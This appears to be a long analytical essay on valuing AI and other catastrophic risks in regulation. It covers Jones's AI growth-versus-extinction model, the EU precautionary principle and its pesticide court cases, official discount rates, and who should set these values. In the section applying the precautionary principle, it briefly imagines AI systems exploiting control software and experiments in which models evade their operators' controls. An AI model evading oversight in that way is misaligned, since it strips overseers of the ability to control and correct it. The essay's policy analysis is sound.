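According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that conventional analysis of one disaster at a time can fail when a society faces several at once, because the risks people already bear affect how much they will pay to avoid another. Adding up separate estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could therefore give the wrong total.

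### The benefits of faster AI

A safety measure that slows AI also delays its benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models this trade-off. In its first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Jones puts the current ratio of life value to consumption at about six, by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year and dividing that by annual consumption of $40,000.

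As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises from six towards ten, at a rate that depends on the elasticity μ. The table adds two rows to Jones's results, one with the μ of 1.25 that the reviewers of the UK discount rate recommend and one with OMB's 2023 value of 1.4.

| Elasticity μ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, UK Treasury in February 2026 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
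| 1.25, UK reviewers | 13 | 3.8 times | 13 percent |
| 1.4, OMB in 2023 | 10 | 2.6 times | 9 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2 percent |

A planner who used the Treasury's value of μ would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Officials chose that value to compare ordinary changes in income, and they are unlikely to have meant to endorse this gamble.

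The result also depends on the other inputs. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the ratio falls to five and the planner should stop immediately, whatever μ is. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". With μ at 2 and the risk at 1 percent, a VSL of $5 million extends the use of AI from 4.5 years to about ten, while a VSL above $16 million means stopping immediately.

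Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. With μ at 2, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because rich people gain little from more wealth but still value a longer life.

Official values also make the cost of delay look large. Medical progress that halved a death rate of 1 percent would save 1.7 million US residents a year, worth $22 trillion at $13 million each. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point is worth $4.4 trillion, as much as getting that progress about ten weeks earlier. If AI has a 10 percent chance of bringing such progress, the break-even delay rises to about two years. These figures value every death equally. Many of the people saved would be old, so an analyst who counted years of life would accept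 a longer delay.

A choice between adopting AI and rejecting it permanently leaves out the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until further safety work stops reducing the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to his model, along with economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting high risks.

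Shulman and Thornley accept that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new cures, and they count this against a policy that puts humanity's long-term survival above almost everything else. Their AI proposals mostly fund research on safety and governance, which need not delay AI. Delay is a serious objection to a rule that holds back the release of new systems, and the analyst would have to estimate how long the delay would last.

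## The European Commission's precautionary principle as a different default

Shulman, Thornley and Jones supplied their own probabilities of catastrophe, which a government agency would struggle to defend in court. European Union law has a precautionary principle for acting without such probabilities. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when the European Commission would act against a possible danger before scientists had established how likely it was. The communication is guidance and does not change EU law, though EU judges quote it.

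### When the principle applies

The Commission can invoke the principle only after officials have identified a possible harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists must also have evaluated the risk and found the data too thin, inconclusive or imprecise to determine it with enough certainty.

The scientific evaluation should be as complete as possible. Scientists identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are, assess who or what is exposed to it, and combine these findings into an estimate of probability and severity. If they can't complete a step, they should report what they don't know and what they assumed to fill the gaps. The European Commission holds that the lack of a numerical probability "should not be used to justify inaction". Officials should also consider minority scientific views, provided that the scientists who hold them are credible and reputable.

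Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision that depends on how much risk society will accept. Officials may do nothing, or only fund research or warn the public. If they go further, the measure must meet five conditions that apply to all EU risk management. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match the chosen level of protection, don't aim at zero risk, and prefer a milder measure that protects equally well | Test models before release instead of banning them, if testing protects people as well |
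| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable situations alike | Put the same duties on French and American developers of equally capable models |
| Consistency | Resemble measures already taken in similar fields | Follow the pattern of existing rules on dangerous pathogens |
| Examination of costs and benefits | Compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term | Count delayed medicines as well as avoided disasters |
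| Review | Change the measure as scientific knowledge changes | Relax the rule if later tests find no dangerous abilities |

EU law requires makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to prove that their products are safe and get approval before selling them. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to show the danger. *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary, explains that officials can shift the burden of proof to the producer as part of a precautionary measure, but only case by case.

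### How far it departs from cost-benefit analysis

The precautionary principle is only partly an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an early international statement of the principle, limited it to "cost-effective measures". The European Commission wants an economic cost-benefit analysis wherever one is appropriate and feasible. It also wants officials to consider whether a measure would work, whether the public would accept it, and other matters that have no price.

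The clearest difference is that the Commission gives health precedence over economic considerations, whereas in a cost-benefit analysis a large enough cost outweighs any number of deaths. The Commission's communication does not specify how much more weight health should get, so nobody can derive a maximum cost per death from it.

The Commission tells officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting, which would be a poor guide to catastrophe. In the worked case, the most likely consequence of rejecting the rule is that no disaster happens and the country saves $5 billion. The comparison therefore leaves out the million deaths, which cost-benefit analysis would at least multiply by their probability.

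An annex to the communication, however, allows scientists with inadequate data to assume the worst, though the Commission admits that several such assumptions together exaggerate the risk. For example, if an estimate is the product of four inputs and a scientist sets each at three times its central value, the result is 81 times the central estimate.

### The bee pesticide cases

In 2012, after pesticide misuse had caused losses of bee colonies, the Commission reopened its approvals of three neonicotinoid insecticides, sold by Bayer and Syngenta, and of BASF's insecticide fipronil. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had about eight months to reassess them. For the neonicotinoids, it found risks to bees from dust drifting during sowing and, depending on the substance, from pollen, nectar or the droplets that plants give off. It could not finish other parts of the assessment.

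In 2013 the Commission banned most uses of the neonicotinoids on around 100 crops, including maize and sunflowers, and also restricted fipronil. All three companies sued. Syngenta also sought at least €367.9 million in compensation, according to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

All sides agreed that losing enough individual bees endangers a colony, but they disagreed about how many. The Commission, relying on EFSA, no longer considered losses above 3.5 percent negligible. Bayer cited a draft limit of 7 percent, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the figure above 20 percent. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission could act before scientists settled the threshold.

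The judges also explained that a company seeking approval for a pesticide must show that the pesticide meets the legal conditions, but if the Commission reopens an approval early, the Commission must show that the pesticide no longer meets them. To do so, the Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, even if the science remains uncertain. A "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture is not enough.

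Bayer and Syngenta argued that restricting neonicotinoids would lead farmers to switch to older pesticides that might hurt bees more. The judges accepted that some farmers would switch, but found that the companies had not shown this would do more damage. Several countries that had already suspended some uses, including Germany and France, had reported no environmental harm. The judges therefore upheld the restrictions.

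BASF won most of its case against the Commission's restrictions on the pesticide fipronil. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by not first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting. The comparison can be fairly rough. In the neonicotinoid case, the judges rejected a complaint about the lack of an impact assessment, partly because the Commission could not have known which alternatives farmers had for every crop across the EU.

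Member states' experts had approved a wider ban on neonicotinoids, covering all field crops, a few weeks before the judgments, according to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*. Bayer appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) dismissed the appeal.

The Commission's victory over Bayer and Syngenta also depended on a specific pesticide law. Since 2011, that law has allowed a pesticide only if bees' exposure to it is negligible or it has no unacceptable effects on their colonies. Legislators set this test, and the precautionary principle made it easier for the Commission to show that the neonicotinoids failed it.

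### The Commission's discount rate

When Commission officials put money values on both costs and benefits, they follow the Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), which recommends a real discount rate of 3 percent, down from 4 percent in the 2017 edition. The Commission notes that many countries use lower rates for health and the environment, but it sets one central rate for everything and asks for extra calculations at rates at least one percentage point higher and lower.

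| Disaster in | Benefit at 2 percent | Benefit at 3 percent | Benefit at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $10.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 30 years | $7.2 billion | $5.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 100 years | $1.8 billion | $0.68 billion | $0.26 billion |

If the disaster in the worked case is thirty years away, the $5 billion rule passes at today's rate but would have failed at the 2017 rate. If it is a hundred years away, the rule fails at all three rates.

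The 2000 communication has no discount rate. When judging whether a measure is proportionate, officials must consider long-term effects, including harm that appears ten or twenty years later or falls on future generations. The Commission reasons that people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. An official relying on this passage could support the 100-year version of the rule, while a colleague using the toolbox would report that this version's costs were more than seven times its benefits.

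The European Commission plans to gradually incorporate the measures from its April 2026 reform of EU rule-making into the toolbox. Verfassungsblog (2026) published a legal commentary arguing that the reform legitimises a growing practice of curtailed impact assessments. In June, more than 60 campaign groups, trade unions and academics warned that the reform would make impact assessments easier to skip, according to The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026). The fipronil judgment limits how far the Commission can curtail or skip these assessments, at least for precautionary measures.

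### The worked case without a probability

Suppose nobody can defend the claim that the rule cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage point. Under the EU principle, a government could still adopt the rule provisionally if scientists had credible evidence of the danger and ministers judged the danger unacceptable. It could also choose a milder measure or none.

Tests in which AI systems found and exploited flaws in control software would make the risk of an attack on a power grid more than conjecture. The claim that a future system might decide to kill everyone is closer to what the judges call purely hypothetical, unless experiments with existing systems show relevant behaviour, such as evading their operators' controls. This is an extrapolation from pesticide law, and a court might require stronger or weaker evidence for AI.

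The principle allows more doubt about the size of the danger than about whether the rule would work. A measure must be able to achieve the chosen level of protection, so a government that couldn't explain how the rule would stop dangerous releases would have a weak case even if the danger were well established.

The European Commission would keep a precautionary measure for as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. The measure would end because of new knowledge rather than on a fixed date. In the worked case, test results showing that the systems lack the dangerous abilities, or that a cheaper safeguard protects people equally well, would justify repealing or softening the rule. Nobody would first have to prove that the risk was zero, because the General Court of the European Union considers such proof generally impossible. Conclusive evidence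 of danger would also end the rule's provisional status, since the government could then defend it as an ordinary safety measure.

A provisional rule is easier to defend if most of its cost comes later and stops on repeal, because a review can then still save money. The rule in the worked case costs $5 billion today, and repealing it in three years because of new evidence would recover none of that. If developers instead paid $500 million a year for ten years, repeal after three years would save $3.5 billion.

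Someone also has to do the research. The Commission wrote, about food safety measures under world trade rules, that governments should not be able to cite budgets or political priorities to justify excessive delays. An AI rule without a similar obligation could stay provisional indefinitely, especially if each new generation of models raised the same questions again.

### Whether the AI Act is precautionary

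The AI Act's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market and data protection, and its articles do not invoke the precautionary principle. The EU's pesticide law, by contrast, names the principle in its preamble. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but EU judges treat it as a general principle of law that also covers public health and safety. They could therefore use it to interpret the AI Act.

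Some of the Act's provisions are precautionary in spirit. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the developer persuades them otherwise. Nobody has shown that danger begins at that threshold. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", a standard that resembles the one in the pesticide case.

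But unlike pesticide makers, developers of these models don't need official approval before release. A code of practice for them, published in 2025, explicitly applies the precautionary principle to systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Signing the code is optional, though, so the principle has less force there than in pesticide law.

The 2026 Omnibus moves away from precaution, because postponing the duties for high-risk systems leaves people exposed for longer to whatever harm those duties would prevent. The precautionary principle doesn't forbid a postponement, but an official who took it seriously would compare that harm with the savings to companies.

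### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House's regulatory office, argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. The strong version restricts any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. But restricting an activity can cause serious harm too. A rule that delays an AI system might also delay a medicine the system would have helped discover. Nobody can prove that either releasing or delaying the system is safe, so the principle forbids both.

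Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction because vivid dangers hold their attention. People can easily picture a rogue AI system, but a patient who dies because a drug was never discovered looks like any other patient who died of the disease.

The Commission's version is weaker than the one Sunstein attacks, because officials must compare action with inaction. His objection still applies when there are deaths on both sides. Giving health precedence over economic considerations doesn't settle the choice between victims of an AI disaster and patients waiting for a cure. In the neonicotinoid case, the judges handled a similar conflict by requiring different amounts of evidence. The Commission needed only reasonable doubts about the neonicotinoids, while the companies had to demonstrate that the substitutes would be harmful. This avoids paralysis, but only by making the dangers of regulation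 harder to establish than those of the product.

Sunstein would reserve special precaution for catastrophes. This removes many conflicts, since few regulations have catastrophic side effects, but for AI the result depends on how officials define a catastrophe. If a million deaths are enough, the disaster in the worked case qualifies, but so might a delay to medical progress that would have saved a million people. If only extinction counts, the disaster in the worked case doesn't qualify, and the delay usually doesn't either.

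Another reply is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a decision rule called maximin. It needs no probabilities and can rank options even when all of them are dangerous. The table shows maximin applied to the worked case, with each death valued at $13 million.

| | The rule prevents a disaster | No disaster either way | A disaster happens despite the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | −$5 billion | −$5 billion | −$13.005 trillion |
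| Reject the rule | −$13 trillion | 0 | −$13 trillion |

If officials ignore the last column, the worst outcome is a loss of $5 billion with the rule and $13 trillion without it, so maximin favours the rule. If they include that column, a disaster can happen even with the rule, so the rule only adds $5 billion to the worst loss and maximin rejects it. Maximin would reject any costly measure that makes a disaster less likely without eliminating the risk or reducing the damage, and most safety policies are of this kind. Minimax regret, the method that Freeman and Groom mention, still favours the rule because it compares the two options within each column.

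The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, would use maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The rule in the worked case does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. A permanent worldwide halt to AI development would come closer, but people with incurable diseases would care a great deal about the gains they had lost.

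### The value choices inside precaution

The Commission's list of protected interests covers the environment and the health of humans, animals and plants, and EU judges add public safety. Mass death from AI would clearly harm these interests, but a permanent loss of human control over government might not, unless it also endangered people's health or safety. Lost income from slower growth counts only as an economic consideration, even though many people would accept some risk to their health for a higher income.

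Officials also have to decide which scientists' opinions to consider. Well-known AI researchers disagree about whether extinction is a realistic danger, so the instruction to heed a reputable minority could be enough to trigger action even if most researchers think it isn't. Officials who agree on what every researcher has said could still disagree about how much support a warning needs.

The burden of proof alone can decide whether an AI system is released. Suppose a government allows a system only if its chance of causing a disaster is below 1 in 1,000, and credible estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If the developer must prove that the risk is below the limit, it can't, and the system stays off the market. If the regulator must prove that the risk is above the limit, it can't either, and the system is released. A government that puts the burden on developers would rather block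 a safe system than release a dangerous one, and more data about the system couldn't show whether that preference is right.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also a value choice. The General Court of the European Union leaves political institutions to set the "critical probability threshold" above which a harm is unacceptable. A precautionary decision therefore still implies a probability, even if ministers never state it. Suppose a government rejects a $5 billion road programme that would certainly save 500 lives, but adopts the $5 billion AI rule as a precaution. If it values all deaths equally and ignores timing, it must believe the rule cuts the chance of the disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points.

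## Who has the authority to set these values

The executive made the recent changes to official defaults in the United States, the UK and the Netherlands, but the three governments differed a good deal in whom they consulted and who could overrule the experts.

### How three governments changed their defaults

OMB drafted the new Circular A-4, judged the objections to it and made the final decision. It published the draft in April 2023, took public comments for 74 days and received 4,498 submissions. An outside contractor chose nine university-based reviewers after a public call for nominations. They met once by video, without seeking consensus, and then wrote separate reports. OMB published the final circular in November with a long reply to its critics.

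In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to restore the old circular. The order gave OMB no discretion and did not require public comment or expert review first.

Under the terms of reference in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), a British minister appointed two academics, Freeman and Groom, and gave them full authority over their report, but the Treasury kept the right to reject their recommendations. The Treasury also wrote the eight questions they had to answer, none of which covered how much a prevented death is worth or whether foreigners should count.

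Freeman and Groom held seven online meetings with 20 academics and three with officials from 20 public bodies, and ran an open survey. Of the 404 people who opened the survey, 112 answered at least one question and 69 answered at least 20. Fewer than a tenth of the respondents had their highest qualification outside economics, finance and accounting, so the survey mostly recorded economists' views on a partly ethical subject. Freeman ran a workshop in Nottingham to hear from other disciplines.

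Some outside groups took explicit ethical positions. In its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, asked for zero pure time preference so that the Treasury would not discount future generations. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 percent, but published their reasons and every written comment from the survey, so critics can see what they rejected. Ministers then accepted most of their recommendations.

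In the Netherlands, a working group of officials and outside experts reviews the discount rates about every five years and reports to the government, which sets them. The finance minister has sent earlier reports to parliament with the cabinet's response. Members can question the minister about the rates, but the government can set them without a parliamentary vote.

### What the American reviewers advised

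In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, Blomquist (2025) claims that OMB ignored a near consensus among its own reviewers on the discount rate, income weights and effects abroad. He was one of the nine reviewers and quotes each report to support the claim. The table shows what the reviewers said about the main discount rate, which OMB's draft had set at 1.7 percent.

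| Reviewer | Advice on the main rate |
|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | Lower than before, with several rates |
| Glenn Blomquist | At least 3.4 percent |
| Cary Coglianese | Several rates, including 3 percent |
| Joseph Cordes | 3 percent, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives |
| Scott Farrow | 3 percent |
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2 percent |
| William Pizer | 3 percent, of which 1 point is for risk |
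| Christina Romer | 2 to 3 percent |
| Kip Viscusi | 2 percent, with 3 percent as an alternative |

Blomquist overstates the agreement in reading this as near consensus on about 3 percent. Two reviewers asked for 2 percent, the rate that OMB adopted, and Romer's range includes it. Pizer also wanted 2 percent before adding a premium for risk. In the worked case, the 30-year version of the rule passes at 2 or 3 percent but fails at Blomquist's 3.4 percent, where the benefit is $4.8 billion and the cost is $5 billion.

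Blomquist has a better case on alternative rates. All nine reviewers wanted agencies either to show results at other rates or to publish enough detail for readers to calculate those results themselves. By his account, the final circular left little room for higher rates.

His claim is strongest on income weights. Eight of the nine wanted the main analysis to count every dollar equally, and Romer didn't say which version should come first. OMB nevertheless let agencies lead with a weighted estimate. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, proposes that analysts show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to "decision-makers and the political process". This would only partly keep the value choice away from analysts, because counting every dollar equally is also a judgment about how much a poor person's dollar matters.

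The reviewers reached no consensus on how to treat effects abroad, so OMB did not ignore one. Blomquist and OMB describe the reviewers' reports differently. Blomquist finds that most reviewers wanted the main analysis to cover American citizens and residents. OMB lists Aldy, Farrow, Gillingham and Pizer as broadly supportive of its approach, and names only Viscusi and Blomquist among those who wanted global effects confined to a supplement. Pizer's report can be read either way because he wanted a domestic focus by default but accepted a global main analysis for certain reasons, a position close to what OMB wrote.

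OMB's reply begins with general praise, including remarks from five of the reviewers. Viscusi, for example, had called the draft "very well done", though he also wanted OMB to delete its section on weights. OMB acknowledged that experts had raised concerns about particular proposals. But it answered the reviewers and the public together and called them all "commenters", which makes it hard to see where it overruled its chosen experts. Answering each reviewer's main objections separately would have made the review a stronger check. Cordes later wrote that there were eight reviewers, but the published list has nine names.

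### Whether an order can restore the old text

One argument against the 2025 repeal relies on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as part of a spending law. The Act requires OMB to report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal rules. OMB must also give agencies guidelines that standardise how they measure those costs and benefits, and arrange independent, external peer review of the guidelines.

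A president can't cancel a statutory duty by executive order. If the statute requires peer review for every change to the guidelines, OMB could not lawfully replace the 2023 circular without it. On this view, returning to an old text is still a change, particularly when its data are two decades old.

The government has a good answer, because the Act doesn't specify a discount rate or say that a review expires. The 2003 circular went through public comment and peer review before OMB first issued it, so reinstating it left agencies with reviewed guidelines. The argument against reinstating it would be stronger if the president had abolished the guidelines or replaced them with a text that no outsider had examined.

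A challenger would also have trouble getting a court to hear the case, because Circular A-4 instructs agencies and gives nobody else enforceable rights. The challenger would have to show that the guidance itself had harmed them. It would be easier to challenge a particular regulation, or the repeal of one, and argue that the agency had relied on an unreasonable analysis. A judge could then reject that analysis without deciding whether the president had the power to restore the circular. The Act therefore gives Congress a way to demand a reviewed method, but as written it does little to protect any particular value in that method.

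### How far experts disagree

Setting these values would still require a political choice even with better experts. In the 2018 survey by Drupp and colleagues, more than 200 economists who had published on discounting disagreed about facts as well as ethics. Their median forecast of long-run growth per person was 1.6 percent a year, but individual forecasts ranged from −2 to 5 percent. Their answers on pure time preference varied more, from zero to 8 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points compared with 0.9 for growth.

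An analyst who takes pure time preference from the survey has to choose between its mean, its median and its most common answer. That choice changes the result in the 100-year version of the worked case. In the next table, the value per death rises with income, so pure time preference is the whole effective discount rate.

| Answer in the survey | Pure time preference | Benefit of the $5 billion rule |
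|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0 percent | $13.0 billion |
| Median | 0.5 percent | $7.9 billion |
| Mean | 1.1 percent | $4.4 billion |

The rule passes if the government uses the median and fails if it uses the mean of the same answers.

The same economists agreed much more about the final discount rate. Their median was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Agreement on the rate may be all a government needs for roads and other projects whose benefits are measured in money, but it is not enough for deaths far in the future, because different values of δ and μ can produce the same rate. With growth of 1.6 percent, an economist who sets δ at zero and μ at 1.25 gets 2 percent, as does one who sets δ at 1.2 percent and μ at 0.5. On the assumption used in the table, the first would value the 100-year benefit at $13 billion and the second at $3.9 billion.

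Experts also disagree about what kind of evidence should count. Drupp and colleagues asked economists how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to forecasts of financial returns. According to Freeman and Groom, the median weight on justice was 70 percent, with answers from zero to 100. In a smaller survey of philosophers by Nesje and colleagues, the median was 80 percent, which is closer to the economists' figure than the two professions' reputations suggest.

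### The case for executive guidance

Central guidance lets a government compare measures across agencies. If each regulator chose its own values, one might spend ten times as much as another to prevent a death without anyone intending it. Cordes worried that agencies would choose different values in this way because the 2023 draft was open to several methods. The subject is also technical enough that even specialists can get it wrong. Cordes, using Britain as an example, gave its pure time preference as 1.5 percent, which combines the actual 0.5 percent with a separate 1 percentage point for catastrophe.

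Ministers and presidents answer to voters, unlike the academics who advise them. A new government that thinks regulation has become too strict has a democratic claim to change how its agencies assess rules. It can also correct a mistake faster than a legislature can amend a law.

These advantages are smaller in practice. British discount rates vary even for money. The Treasury discounts public-sector pension promises at 1.7 percent above consumer price inflation, while the rate for personal injury compensation is 0.5 percent after inflation. Different purposes can justify different rates, but Freeman and Groom found no sign that these rates came from a coordinated view of those purposes. Corrections have also been slow. OMB left its 2003 circular in place for two decades, and the Treasury kept its 3.5 percent rate for even longer.

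Elections give voters little control over choices like these. A voter may know that a candidate wants less regulation without knowing that this could mean a 7 percent discount rate, or that such a rate makes a death in thirty years count about an eighth as much as a death today. Legislators are better placed to question these choices, but they often see only the final cost-benefit ratio.

Parliament's control is also weaker over regulation than over spending. Freeman and Groom point out that changing the Green Book discount rate affects which projects look best within a department's budget but not the size of that budget, which ministers set in advance. An AI safety rule puts most of its costs on companies instead of a department's budget, so without a vote in Parliament, a lower rate can justify a larger total burden and a higher one can justify removing protections.

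Foreigners and people not yet born can't vote for the executive, although they may bear much of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Having a legislature set these values wouldn't solve this, since its members answer to the same voters, but it would at least force someone to defend in public how much weight foreigners and future generations receive.

The strongest practical objection is that the rules are unstable. American agencies had to switch methods twice in about a year, and British policy has changed a great deal over a longer period. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury raised its discount rate from 8 percent in 1967 to 10 percent in 1969, partly because the devaluation of sterling had put pressure on resources. In 1980 departments used 7 percent instead of 5 to offset their own optimistic forecasts. The rate was 5 percent in 1982 and 6 percent by the end of that decade. With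 deaths valued at a constant $13 million, the 30-year version of the worked case would have failed at all of these rates and at the 3.5 percent that followed, but it passes at the 3 percent adopted in 2026.

Some of these changes reflected better theory and lower returns on capital. In others, governments used the discount rate to deal with a shortage of money or biased forecasts, which they could have tackled directly. This lowered the estimated value of safety rules with distant benefits, although those rules had caused neither problem.

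### Putting the values in a statute

A legislature could write a discount rate into law, as Congress did for water projects when it tied their rate to government bond yields. A rate set by law is harder to change, whether it is good or bad. If Congress had enacted the 7 percent rate in 1992, OMB could not have dropped it in 2023. The legislature might also choose a rate because it helps the projects it favours.

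Personal injury law in England and Wales may offer a better way to divide this work between legislators, ministers and experts. Courts use a discount rate to turn an injured person's future losses into a lump sum. Parliament has defined what the rate should represent, roughly the return a claimant could expect from investing the money with limited risk. The Lord Chancellor sets the number after consulting an expert panel and must review it at least every five years, so it can be adjusted as markets change.

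For catastrophic risk, this approach would have legislators decide whether to give later wellbeing less weight, whether to count deaths abroad and whether to value the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent. Officials would still estimate growth, the risk premium and willingness to pay for safety. This division would be imperfect because the elasticity μ depends on both evidence and ethics. Legislators might also avoid an awkward question by writing a law vague enough to leave the answer to officials. But even a vague reference to future generations would at least give a court or a parliamentary committee a standard to test an analysis against.

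### Asking citizens

A government could instead put the ethical questions to a panel of ordinary people. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should offer, ran a Citizens Council of about 30 members for more than a decade from 2002. Its members heard evidence and debated questions such as whether a patient's age should affect priority. NICE kept these social judgements separate from scientific ones, which it left to specialists. A similar panel could consider discounting. Unlike people answering a short survey, its members would have time to learn what a discount rate implies.

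It is less clear what such a panel would choose. Freeman and Groom report that when researchers ask people to compare public benefits for different generations, the answers usually imply a time preference rate of about 1 percent or less. But a 2026 study by Disque and colleagues used a similar approach and found about 4 percent. At that rate, the 100-year benefit in the worked case falls to $0.26 billion, assuming as before that the value per death rises over time. The answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, and respondents struggle to think about very long periods.

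Citizens' panels could end up protecting future people less, even though some supporters hope they would protect them more. Freeman and Groom describe two views of social welfare that would respond differently to that result. On one, policy should reflect the preferences citizens actually have. On the other, which they call a "Government House" approach, the government decides what is best for society and the people in it. A panel can inform a government that takes either view, but it can't tell the government which view to take, and people not yet born would still have no representative on it.

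### One rate or several

Governments could also show the disagreement by reporting results under several values. The American reviewers wanted this for discount rates, but Freeman and Groom want the Green Book to give a single rate for each benefit and to drop sensitivity tests on that rate.

The main argument given against reporting a range around a present value is that the value is already an average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability and by how much people would value extra money in it. Analysts' uncertainty about future growth should be included in that average, which is a single number and has no range to report. Reporting one might also count a project's risk twice, once in the discount rate and again in the range.

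Freeman and Groom accept that disagreement about pure time preference is different, because nobody can average it away with probabilities, but they object on practical grounds to handing each analyst two answers. The disagreement affects every public project, so they think the Treasury should settle it once. The Treasury did not explain, for example, how the result of its second calculation, with zero pure time preference, should affect the decision. One government respondent to their survey doubted that departments applied the test consistently. Freeman and Groom also say they looked for evidence that such tests are useful in practice and found none.

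Sensitivity tests could lead to inconsistent decisions, because a department that finds benefits above costs in one test and below costs in another could choose whichever result suits its minister. The economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees warned in 1974 that such tests can become an excuse for not quantifying things. If the Treasury keeps the tests, Freeman and Groom want it to tell departments exactly how to interpret and use them.

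Some of their other objections are weaker when applied to a test of an ethical value. They note that ranges for the parts of a project don't add up to the range for the whole, which is true of high and low estimates from a probability distribution but not of present values calculated at a second fixed rate. A calculation with zero pure time preference doesn't count risk twice, because this parameter contains no allowance for risk. The lack of a rule for choosing between the results is a weakness only if the analyst is supposed to choose. When the results differ because of ethics, an elected minister has a better claim to make that choice.

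Freeman and Groom's own discussion of pure time preference also supports a zero-preference test for distant effects. They describe work by Antony Millner on planners who admit that they may later change their ethical theory. If those planners might still come to favour a rate of zero, their time preference for the far future tends towards zero. Freeman and Groom call this a principled reason to give the test particular weight at long horizons, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to drop it.

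Both groups of experts could largely accept publishing undiscounted figures as a compromise. Romer asked OMB to make agencies publish undiscounted costs and benefits for every year, so that anyone could apply another rate. Freeman and Groom also want undiscounted benefits published. This takes little work, but it mainly helps people who know how to do the calculation.

For most projects, one official rate is enough. An analyst could add a test only when a reasonable change in an ethical value would reverse the result, and the Treasury could set the alternative values in advance so that departments couldn't choose their own. On the same assumption about rising values per death, the 10-year version of the worked case would need no extra figure, because it passes at all three of the survey's summary values for pure time preference. For the 100-year version, the analyst would tell the minister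 in the summary that the rule is worth its cost only if pure time preference is below about 1 percent.
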